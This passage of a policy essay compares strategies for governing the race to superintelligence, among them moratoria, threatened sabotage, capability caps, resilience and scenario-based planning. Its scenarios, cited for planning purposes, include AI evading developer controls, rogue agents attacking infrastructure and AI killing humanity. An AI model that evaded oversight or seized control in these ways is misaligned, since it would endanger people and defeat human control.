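A moratorium can work only if every state able to build the forbidden systems joins and others can detect cheating. Mitre warns that a moratorium could let China or another country race ahead. Many critics treat the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states would be better off if both paused, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, replies that under certain conditions a pause serves a state's own interest. For example, a government that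 expects to die in the catastrophe it causes has less reason to cheat. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that this fear stops only some cheating, and that a state which mainly wants to get ahead will hold back only if it expects others to detect its cheating.

Detection may become harder with time. If better methods cut the computing power needed to train a dangerous model by two-thirds every year, then after three years inspectors who once watched only the largest data centres would also have to watch sites one twenty-seventh the size.

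In the autumn of 2026, safety researchers argued about whether one company should stop without waiting for the others. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports working for a global pause but wants a fallback in case that effort fails. Under the fallback, the companies that take alignment most seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead allowed, perhaps two to six months, and use their most advanced AI for alignment research. Alexander thinks a company that stopped on its own would give up its place in this fallback while doing little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

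Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers that a company could stop training on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody followed. In Dewar's terms, this plan includes a hedge against the failure of its main assumption, that a pause by one company will prompt others. The hedge works only if the company can tell whether rivals are responding, and Irving concedes that the evidence would be ambiguous and that companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. Commercial pressure also works against any pause. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security after finding how good Astra was at hacking. It later released the model although the testers could not say whether it was safe.

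### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that needs no treaty. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival close to superintelligence has reason to fear for its survival, because the rival may use the AI against it or lose control of the AI. It will therefore disable the project if it can. The attack might begin with covert interference in training. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how it could extend to strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. If every state expects this response, none will bid for dominance. The proposal also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying economically competitive.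 At best, the standoff would give rivals who don't trust each other more time.

RAND researchers criticised the idea in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Michael Mazarr restated and extended the criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is hard to believe. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence quickly could also block an attack meant to stop it. With both sides watching anxiously for a threshold that neither could identify, a misreading might start a war.

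Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first. MAIM is supposed to be stable because each side can disarm the other that way.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that no superpower would let a rival gain an insurmountable advantage, so the urge to sabotage will exist with or without a doctrine, and that stabilising measures could turn it into a system of deterrence. This answers the critics' charge that MAIM would create the danger, but not their doubts about whether sabotage would work. The objection about hundreds of targets applies mainly to physical attacks. A cyberattack on a single training run would be far easier, but it might also do much less to stop a rival, who could repair the damage and start again.

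The lack of a threshold is harder to overcome. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only estimate a wide range for how much AI had sped up the company's research. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, yet it would have to decide whether to risk a war.

### An agreement that caps what AI can do

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, recommends an international deal called Plan A. The group does not expect the winner of the current race to have much of a lead or to slow down voluntarily. Even if the winner's AI were aligned, a handful of people would control the world's only superintelligences for some months.

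The article *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*, from the Japanese technology site ITmedia, outlines the plan. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop training new models while continuing to use existing ones, and by 2030 most countries have joined a consortium to manage AI. Until 2035, countries deploy AI in stages but cap its ability at the level of top human experts. They keep the cap until 2039 while researchers perfect alignment and ways of verifying it. From 2040 they relax the limits, with AI systems helping to check their successors. All AI research is public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

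In the scenario, this brings great wealth without superintelligence. By 2035 AI does about 85% of human labour, the economy grows by around 100% a year, and each American receives about a million dollars a year from the proceeds.

Plan A depends on governments agreeing in time. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) presents this as a modest foundation for further talks. Plan A would require much more, since each government would have to open its most valuable industry to the other. Several of the plan's authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two years before the deal in the plan's scenario. They chose 2029 to make the scenario concrete and want a deal sooner, but if their new forecast is right, negotiators have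 very little time.

The deal has to survive attempts to cheat after it is signed. RAND points out that a government cannot prove it is complying if it cannot see what its own AI industry is doing. The threat of punishment also weakens when AGI seems close, because little time remains to carry it out. Public research makes secret work easier to notice, but a country that left the deal would keep all the research the world had shared. Plan A's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power. Plan A therefore relies on a threat of destruction, as MAIM does, though inspections would give each side far better information about when to act on it.

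The plan also assumes that capping AI's ability keeps the world stable. An economy that doubled every year would be 16 times larger after four years, and a country that used its growth better than its rivals could gain a huge military advantage with only expert-level AI. To prevent this, the plan spreads computing power and robot production across many countries, which gives inspectors more places to watch.

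### Resilience

The strategies so far try to control who builds advanced AI, or when. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, from RAND (2026), starts instead from experts' disagreement about how fast AI will advance and how fast it should. It recommends that governments make resilience the central aim of policy. Resilience here means the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. It differs from waiting to see what happens, which leaves institutions no stronger when a shock arrives. The paper cites social media as a case where governments did nothing and society was poorly prepared.

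Some of the work has precedents in civil defence and in preparations for terrorism after September 2001, which another 2026 RAND paper draws on. The paper notes that firms, cities and infrastructure operators can contribute as well as national governments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change.

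Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium, an alternative to MAIM that incorporates resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would improve its intelligence on AI progress and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into protecting infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity and preparing society to keep functioning during disruption. At best, AI would cause a series of serious but separate emergencies, each leaving the world better prepared for the next.

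Resilience requires emergencies to be small enough to recover from and far enough apart to learn from. Mazarr expects this because superintelligence, in Mazarr's view, will come through a thousand small steps and arrive at different times in different fields, and discoveries will still need testing and factories. AI's uneven record on checkable and uncheckable work supports the claim that fields will advance at different times. But progress in 2026 is evidence against the slow pace Mazarr expects, since at the latest rate AI time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Resilience also offers little protection against an AI that takes control permanently, because nobody would be in a position to recover. Planners can hedge by funding alignment research and some means of stopping development alongside resilience.

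### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply resilience to the danger of war. They would protect the American AI industry from attack and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that no country would see much to gain by striking first. They do not propose trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

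In a RAND (2026) podcast, Frelinger and Mueller compare developing AGI to shooting unmapped rapids, where governments have limited control over speed and direction and must keep the boat upright. Their approach takes its name from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack might disarm it, so leaders felt pressure to act at once in a crisis. By the late 1960s both sides had weapons that could survive an attack, so their leaders could wait. Frelinger and Mueller want a similar situation with AI, in which misjudging a rival would not be fatal. At best, the strategy prevents a ruinous war, whichever country is ahead.

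The analogy works less well if AI gives one side a decisive advantage. A submarine that survives a first strike can still destroy the attacker's cities, however advanced the attacker's other weapons are, but data centres that survive an attack protect their owner only if the AI running in them can cope with whatever the rival has built. Rideout therefore depends on defences keeping up through a long and uneven transition. It also does little about a company losing control of its own AI, because it mainly addresses conflict between states.

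Rideout cannot easily coexist with MAIM. It hardens and disperses data centres to make war less tempting, but this removes the vulnerability that MAIM relies on to deter racing.

### RAND's Freedom of Action proposal

RAND's most ambitious attempt to address these disagreements, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (2026), describes seven archetypal strategies without choosing among them. Real policies mix these strategies. Matt Chessen, presenting the work for RAND, argued that each strategy relies on unresolved assumptions and has its own characteristic way of going wrong.

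Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, lists five uncertainties that the paper uses to compare the strategy archetypes: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether states can cooperate to hold back, whether one country can gain a decisive advantage, and whether a country can suppress others' AI programmes. This comparison shows the weak point of each archetype.

| Archetype | What the United States would do | Weak point |
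|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead development and suppress other programmes | Rivals catch up or withstand suppression |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China | Members will not share control or accept inspection |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally through voluntary commitments, independent evaluation and incident reports, and prepare to recover from accidents | Developers break their promises, or the first great accident is too large |
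| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds | One capable state refuses or cheats unseen |
| Deterrence | Stop its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | A hidden programme survives after the United States has given up its lead |
| Continuity of society | Build hardened, self-sustaining settlements so that some people survive | Hostile AI can reach the settlements |
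| Acceleration | Rely on markets, competition and rapid trial to make AI safe | Danger is close, and the first serious error leaves no second trial |

Under MAIM, states keep developing AI and threaten only bids for dominance. The archetype that RAND calls deterrence goes further. Plan A combines a temporary moratorium with co-development. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

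RAND itself recommends Freedom of Action, which means building the ability to follow any of several strategies and choosing between them as the unknowns become clearer. The government would invest in AI safety and in tools that preserve human control, develop ways to track what developers at home and abroad are doing, and create technology to verify agreements. It would also modernise its security agencies, write emergency plans and help citizens and firms adapt. Much of this follows from *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which argues that people can gain the benefits of AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible.

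Freedom of Action also depends on the assumption that the United States can keep its options open, without unacceptable expense or other sacrifices, until it knows enough to choose. Clark expects the expense alone to be considerable. Trying to preserve one option can also undermine another. Staying close to dominance means advancing AI quickly, but a moratorium becomes harder to enforce as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Preparing to destroy foreign programmes could convince China that an attack was coming and make co-development impossible.

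Options also expire, and Chessen acknowledges that committing too late is as harmful as committing too early. A government that keeps preparing for a moratorium while companies build superintelligence has in effect chosen acceleration. The value of keeping a choice open therefore depends on whether the government learns something decisive before the choice disappears, and AI may advance faster than governments learn.

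The assumption is much safer for the cheaper preparations. Inspection technology, trained officials and emergency plans take years to build, serve several archetypes at once, and do not require the United States to give up its lead. Freedom of Action is a good guide to this kind of spending. It is less useful for deciding how fast AI should advance in the meantime, a decision that favours some archetypes over others.

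### Steps that make sense under several strategies

Ten months earlier, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) surveyed existing AI strategies and described six archetypes of its own. It deals mainly with an industrial revolution that would change productivity and national power, perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim, whereas the later RAND paper also plans for humanity's survival. Mazarr and Agachi argued that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained useful short- and medium-term steps, but that the country still lacked a comprehensive strategy.

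Mazarr and Agachi ended by identifying several no-regret steps as foundations for a fuller strategy. These are actions worth taking whichever strategy later turns out to be right. This approach is less demanding for planners than Freedom of Action because they only have to find measures that would be useful under each of the six archetypes, rather than keep all six available.

Few measures strictly pass that test. Hardening data centres helps a country that is racing or trying to withstand the transition, but it undermines MAIM and could make Plan A's threat against cheats less credible. Faster chip production helps in a race but makes a moratorium harder to police.

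Knowing what AI can do and who is building it is useful under several strategies. A racing government needs this information to tell whether it is ahead, and the parties to a moratorium or to Plan A need it to detect cheating. Mazarr includes it in Resilient Equilibrium, and Mitre lists avoiding technological surprise among the minimum steps for any government. A government could still regret gathering it, because the same intelligence would help a saboteur choose targets, and in Bostrom's racing model teams that know more about each other's progress take less care. A planner could reduce that danger by choosing inspection methods that confirm compliance without revealing how a model works.

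Any of the main strategies could fail while its supporters still believed in it, so a planner who adopts one should decide beforehand what evidence would count against it.

| Strategy | Load-bearing assumption | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Racing for a lead | The lead lasts long enough to use, and the leader controls its AI | Rivals match new capabilities within months, or the leader's most capable models evade its controls |
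| Moratorium | All capable states join, and others can detect cheating | A major state refuses inspection, or small sites can train models above the threshold |
| Threatened sabotage | States can recognise a dangerous project in time and disable it | Developers disperse and harden their data centres, or intelligence agencies misjudge a rival's progress |
| Plan A | The United States and China agree before AI research is automated, and the cap holds | Research speeds up sharply while talks on inspection have yet to begin, or inspectors find a secret project |
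| Resilience | Shocks are survivable and leave time to adapt | Each AI-enabled attack does more damage than the last, and repairs take longer |
| AGI Rideout | Defences keep up, so no state gains by striking first | A rival's AI defeats a defence that experts thought secure, or leaders begin to speak of a closing window for action |
| Freedom of Action | Options stay open at a bearable cost until officials know enough to choose | The cost of keeping an option rises faster than its budget, or an option disappears before anyone has decided on it |

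## Testing strategies against many futures

A strategy's load-bearing assumptions can fail in combinations that nobody has thought through. To find those combinations, planners work out how each strategy would do in every one of a set of scenarios. A scenario is an internally consistent description of how things might go, meant for testing plans rather than predicting the future. Planners can build the set by combining the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, telling one story in detail, or having a computer generate thousands of cases.

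### Eight worlds from three questions

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) sort possible futures into eight worlds using three questions, each with two answers. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman used to build AI systems in the US government. The first question is whether AI will accelerate to superintelligence or level off for a long time, with brilliant results in some fields and poor ones in others. The second is whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to imitate American advances later.

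| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a crash programme, tighten export controls, and seek mutual restraint |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead and slow down where safety requires it |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare society for attacks |
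| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Weigh holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Support industry for the long term and spread AI at home and abroad |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and widely shared prosperity |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad before Chinese ones take hold |
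| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

The table is most useful for following a single policy through all eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls on chips as far as enforcement allows in World 1, and they still think controls valuable in World 5. In World 3, their value depends on why copying is easy. If China can make good chips itself, the controls are useless, but if it relies on stealing models or imitating their outputs, they still gain time for the United States. In World 7, controls might even set back American efforts to spread AI abroad. Officials who disagree about export controls may therefore disagree about how easily China can catch up, and intelligence analysts can look for evidence on that.

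Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely and test each proposal against it first. They should then ask what would prevent the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds seem unlikely, and prefer policies that work in several worlds or that they could reverse. The government would keep a plan ready for each world while intelligence agencies watched for signs that a different one was emerging.

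A grid is quick to make and easy to discuss, but it can cover only a few questions. Each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of worlds, so ten questions would make 1,024, too many to write a policy for each. Sullivan and Feldman discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but none of their questions covers how hard alignment is. They suggest separating beneficial from dangerous superintelligence later, if it becomes clear that superintelligence is within reach. Until then, World 2 includes futures in which the United States has a superintelligence it can control and no close rival, as well as futures in which it cannot control its superintelligence.

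One world can also turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence, which would turn World 2 into World 1. American export controls could themselves make it harder for China to catch up. A story can show how one event leads to another more easily than a table can.

### One detailed story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up AI research, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to keep up. The story has two endings. The race continues in one, and development slows in the other, which is more hopeful. In the race ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres, as recounted in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, from the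 Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last. After finishing the draft, they threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

Writing events in order can reveal connections that would not appear in a grid. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches OpenBrain's AI to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. A planner who treated faster research and better hacking as separate yes-or-no questions might miss that they are likely to arrive together, so that the company's secrets become easier to steal just when they are most valuable.

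A specific story is also easier to check than a vague one. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), a self-assessment by AI Futures Project, estimates that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the story described, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The story predicted that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

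For a planner, the story's worst error may be the size of the leading company's lead, rather than the speed of progress. The story puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but by early 2026 the gap between the top American companies was more like zero to two months. A strategy in which the leading company slows down and uses its lead to work on safety therefore looks much better in the story than it would have in reality.

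In April 2026 the *AI 2027 tracker*, an outside scorecard, rated 27 of the story's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. It rated only four as behind, while 13 were still emerging and nobody could yet test the other nine. By then Kokotajlo's group had moved its forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI research by an amount the story did not reach until five months later. This result shows how risky it would have been to discard the story in February because events were behind its schedule, though a single measure with a wide margin of error does not show that events as a whole are now ahead of it.

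Readers can easily forget that a detailed story is one possibility among many. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. Seven months later, they added a note to the website correcting the impression that they had been sure of 2027. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, had rewritten the material to make it more engaging, and it reached a wide audience. Antena 3 reports that Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction.

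Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events can't be more likely together than either is alone.

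The writer of a scenario also decides how everyone in it responds. In the same group's scenario for Plan A, the United States and China sign the deal. A planner who used only that scenario would learn how the deal might work once signed, but much less about what to do if China refused. Kokotajlo and colleagues sensibly offered prizes for rival scenarios, but even a dozen would cover only a small part of what could happen.

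### Robust Decision Making, step by step

A computer can generate far more futures than anyone could write. Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) to use them. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that planners who use RDM run their models to find where each strategy fails, not to predict the future. They look for a robust strategy, one that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

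Suppose a government wants to finish the research needed to make superintelligence safe before superintelligence arrives. Its planners first frame the decision under four headings.

- Uncertainties are the things the government does not control. Here, superintelligence may arrive in any year from 1 to 20, and the safety work may take any whole number of years from 1 to 10. Call that number L. Together these make 200 futures.
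- Levers are the actions available. A quick programme starts at once but can only solve problems that take up to four years. A thorough programme spends three years recruiting people and building laboratories, and can then solve any problem in the grid.
- Relationships connect actions to results, usually through a computer model. Here they are simple arithmetic. The quick programme succeeds if L is at most 4 and superintelligence arrives no earlier than year 1+L. The thorough programme succeeds if it arrives no earlier than year 4+L.
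- Measures define success. This example has one, which is whether the work is finished in time. A real government would also care about cost, secrecy and public support.

The planners then run each strategy in every future. If the safety work takes one year, the quick programme succeeds in the 19 futures where transformative AI arrives in year 2 or later. It succeeds in 18, 17 and 16 futures when the work takes two, three and four years, for a total of 70. The thorough programme succeeds in 115. Both succeed in 58 futures, so a government that runs them side by side succeeds in 127 and fails in 73.

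Next, the planners look for what the failures have in common, a step that RAND calls scenario discovery. They want a short description, or box, that picks out futures in which the strategy fails. They judge a box by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, which is the share of futures inside it that are failures. To find one, they can start with the whole grid and trim away the parts with few failures.

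| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 200 | 73 | 100% | 37% |
| Arrival by year 13 | 130 | 73 | 100% | 56% |
| Arrival by year 13, L at least 5 | 78 | 63 | 86% | 81% |
| Arrival by year 8, L at least 5 | 48 | 48 | 66% | 100% |

The last box contains no successes, so a planner can tell a minister that the strategy always fails if the safety work takes five years or more and superintelligence arrives by year 8. But this box leaves out 25 failures. In 10 of them, the work is fairly easy but superintelligence arrives almost at once. In the other 15, it arrives between years 9 and 13 and the work takes at least six years. The wider box above includes all 15 of these later failures, but also 15 successes. Which box is better depends on whether the minister thinks a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. In real studies with many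 uncertainties, nobody could find the boxes by eye, so analysts use software that trims the edges in much the same way.

The planners can use the failures to revise the strategy. Suppose the government could prepare an international agreement to delay superintelligence by four years. If rivals accept it, the two programmes together succeed in 161 futures instead of 127, but 38 of the 48 futures in the last box still fail. Rescuing all 48 would take a delay of 13 years. Whether rivals will accept is a new uncertainty, so the planners should double the grid to 400 futures and test the strategy again.

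Finally, the planners compare what each strategy gains and gives up. They can do this by measuring regret, the gap between what a strategy achieves in a given future and what the best available strategy would have achieved there. If the agreement is set aside, a government that runs only the thorough programme has regret in 12 futures, where that programme fails but the quick one would have succeeded. Superintelligence arrives between years 2 and 7 in all 12, so the quick programme mainly protects against early arrival. The quick programme also needs its own researchers. If sharing researchers set both programmes back by a year, running both would succeed in only 117 futures, two more than running the thorough programme alone.

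The success rate depends on which futures the planners include, so it is not a probability. The pair succeeds in 64% of the 200 futures, but if the planners had let arrival range up to year 40, the same strategy would have succeeded in 82% of the futures. Among the 80 futures in which superintelligence arrives by year 8, it succeeds in only 22. The box of 48 failures is a better guide to danger than the success rate because it stays the same however far the planners extend the grid.

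### Testing plans for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in the American Southwest, and nobody knows how much water it will carry in the future. In 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's largest dams, began studying the problem with the seven states that share the river. Lempert (2016) describes how the analysts tested strategies in about 24,000 futures and scored each strategy on 26 measures, from water supply and electricity to wildlife and recreation.

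The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for water demand and two for how managers would run the reservoirs, making 23,508 combinations. Some of the sequences came from the historical record or from evidence of ancient climates, and others from climate models. A computer then simulated the dams and reservoirs month by month from 2012 to 2060.

One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery showed that existing policy put this goal at risk when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and flow averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) Both conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so even officials who distrusted climate models had no reason to dismiss the warning.

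The analysts then tested packages of conservation, water recycling, desalination and other projects. Every year, a simulated manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set limits, the manager started the next project on the list. In futures with declining flow, the two most protective packages cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that favoured the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but left Lake Mead critically low more often, and the analysts left officials to decide which mattered more.

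Later work compared packages of this kind with two fixed policies. Keeping existing management did worst in dry futures, while building everything regardless of conditions wasted the most money in wet ones. Strategies that responded to the river's condition avoided both extremes, though they still built too little in the driest futures. If the chance of a severe decline in flow were about 30% or more, even building every project would probably not be enough, and the region would need more drastic measures, such as new ways of pricing and trading water.

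Despite the study, the river's two main reservoirs fell to historic lows. Carly Jerla, who leads the Bureau's long-term planning, said "we were in this Band-Aid mode" (Coyote Gulch, 2025). The Bureau again used methods for deep uncertainty when planning the rules that will apply after 2026. McNeece (2026), in *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators*, reports that the Bureau modelled 1,200 futures for the draft. It attached no probabilities to them, because scientists do not agree on how likely each pattern of flow is. The Bureau's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that analysts judged each option by the range of futures in which it met its goals and by the flows in which it was likely to fail.

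In its *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau concluded that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water use might not stabilise the reservoirs. Thousands of simulations had shown the seven states what could go wrong, but could not settle who should give up water. After four years of talks, the states had still not agreed on long-term rules. Instead of rules lasting about 20 years, the Bureau proposed a flexible ten-year framework, which leaves room for a later deal.

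Some experts also complained that the Bureau's flow estimates did not allow for the scarcity that climate change could bring, according to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026). Even a very large set of futures has limits that someone must choose.

### Models for AI governance

Since 2022, several people have proposed using these methods for AI governance. Analysts would build a computer model with agents that represent governments, companies and the public, each with its own aims and rules of behaviour. They would then run the model through tens of thousands of futures and search for policies that work reasonably well in most of them.

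Possible futures quickly outnumber the scenarios that people can write by hand. In a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, China might block exports, block imports or invade. The chip factories might keep working, close, be captured intact by China or be destroyed by their owners. The United States might have stockpiled chips, built factories at home or done neither, and the Netherlands might or might not restrict sales of the machines that make chips. These four uncertainties produce 72 combinations, even without considering different levels of AI capability.

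Very little of this work exists yet. In 2026 advocates were still looking for people to build a general model that research groups could adapt. Software for running the cases and finding the failures is freely available, so the obstacle is specifying how actions lead to outcomes in the model. Engineers know how much water a reservoir holds and what rules its operators follow, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how Beijing would respond to a halt in American AI training, or of how much a billion dollars of alignment research would improve safety.

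RDM lets analysts run rival models side by side, so they do not have to agree on the relationships. Lifland and colleagues note that people disagree strongly about whether AI time horizons grow faster than exponentially as developers put more computing power and better algorithms into training, and that the answer can change forecasts enormously. An analyst could model both possibilities and see whether the choice of strategy depends on which is true. This works for two or three disputed relationships, but if every relationship is disputed, almost any result is possible, and the analysis may show only that every strategy sometimes fails.

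The closest thing to a working model is the one Kokotajlo's group uses for its forecasts. It generates many possible paths of AI progress from different assumptions, but it mainly covers timing and takeoff and does not test policies. After METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues kept only the paths in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by that month. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those paths was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, because the remaining paths had slower growth.

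The group had thought such a speed-up very unlikely, so a planner who prepared only for the most likely dates would have ignored those paths. By stress-testing the plan against them, the planner could have found out months earlier which preparations would be too late. This is the best argument for using such models, even where their forecasts are poor.

Critics object that any model will omit the most important surprises because nobody will have thought to include them. Some people in AI safety spent years debating whether a developer could keep a dangerous AI isolated from the world. OpenAI then launched in 2015 with a promise to share its research openly. A model built around how well isolation works would have included no future in which a leading developer did not plan to isolate its AI, and running the model more times would not have added one.

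Defenders of the method can reply that a plan does not need to foresee the cause of a surprise if the model includes its effect. An unexpected algorithm, a stolen AI model or a sudden increase in government funding could each bring superintelligence by year 8, and the warning from the 200-future example applies to all three. This reply works for surprises that change a quantity already in the model, such as the date of arrival, but not for those that add a new player or a new kind of harm.

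Models can also make planners overconfident in a way that stories do not, since 20,000 simulations look thorough even if they all share one mistake. If several research groups adapted the same basic model, they would inherit its mistakes, and their plans could all fail at once. They would do better to build a few small models independently and have outsiders look for what the models leave out.

A failure in a crude model deserves more attention than a success. When the two programmes fail because superintelligence arrives in year 6 and the safety work takes seven years, a planner can ask whether those numbers are realistic and what would change the outcome. The 127 successes offer limited reassurance because they all depend on the assumption that finished safety work is sound. The grid has no future in which researchers wrongly believe they have made superintelligence safe.

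## Rehearsing how rivals and institutions react

Rival governments and companies may change their behaviour in response to a plan, whereas the Colorado River does not carry less water because the states that share it have adopted a new one. In the 200-future example, the government's two research programmes succeed in 127 futures, or 161 if rivals accept a four-year delay. But a rival might take the proposal to delay as a sign that superintelligence is close, and speed up. If superintelligence then arrives two years earlier in every future, the programmes succeed in only 107. The government therefore needs some idea of how the rival will react before it can decide whether to propose the delay.

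A computer model can include such reactions only if an analyst writes rules for them. To work out these rules, planners can ask people to play the rivals and watch what they do. Planners can also list what each rival stands to gain or lose and calculate its best move.

### RAND's crisis games

RAND uses a platform called Infinite Potential to run games in which officials and experts face a crisis caused by AI. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios by autumn 2025 and said the aim was preparedness, not prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has now run hundreds of such simulations.

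*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions that last two hours and have ten to 16 players, who need no preparation. The players often act as senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players advise again and reconsider their first answers. Notetakers record the judgements the advice depended on, and the capabilities and "playbooks", or prepared responses, that players wished they had.

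In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that if China was behind the attack, it was an act of war and the United States should prepare for further moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was behind it, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. Because the government could hardly do both, players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In the second turn, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the attack and were taking over factories.

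Players in another scenario disagreed even about their goals. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions in which China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. A foreign government trying to predict Washington's reaction would need to know which of these groups had the most influence on the president.

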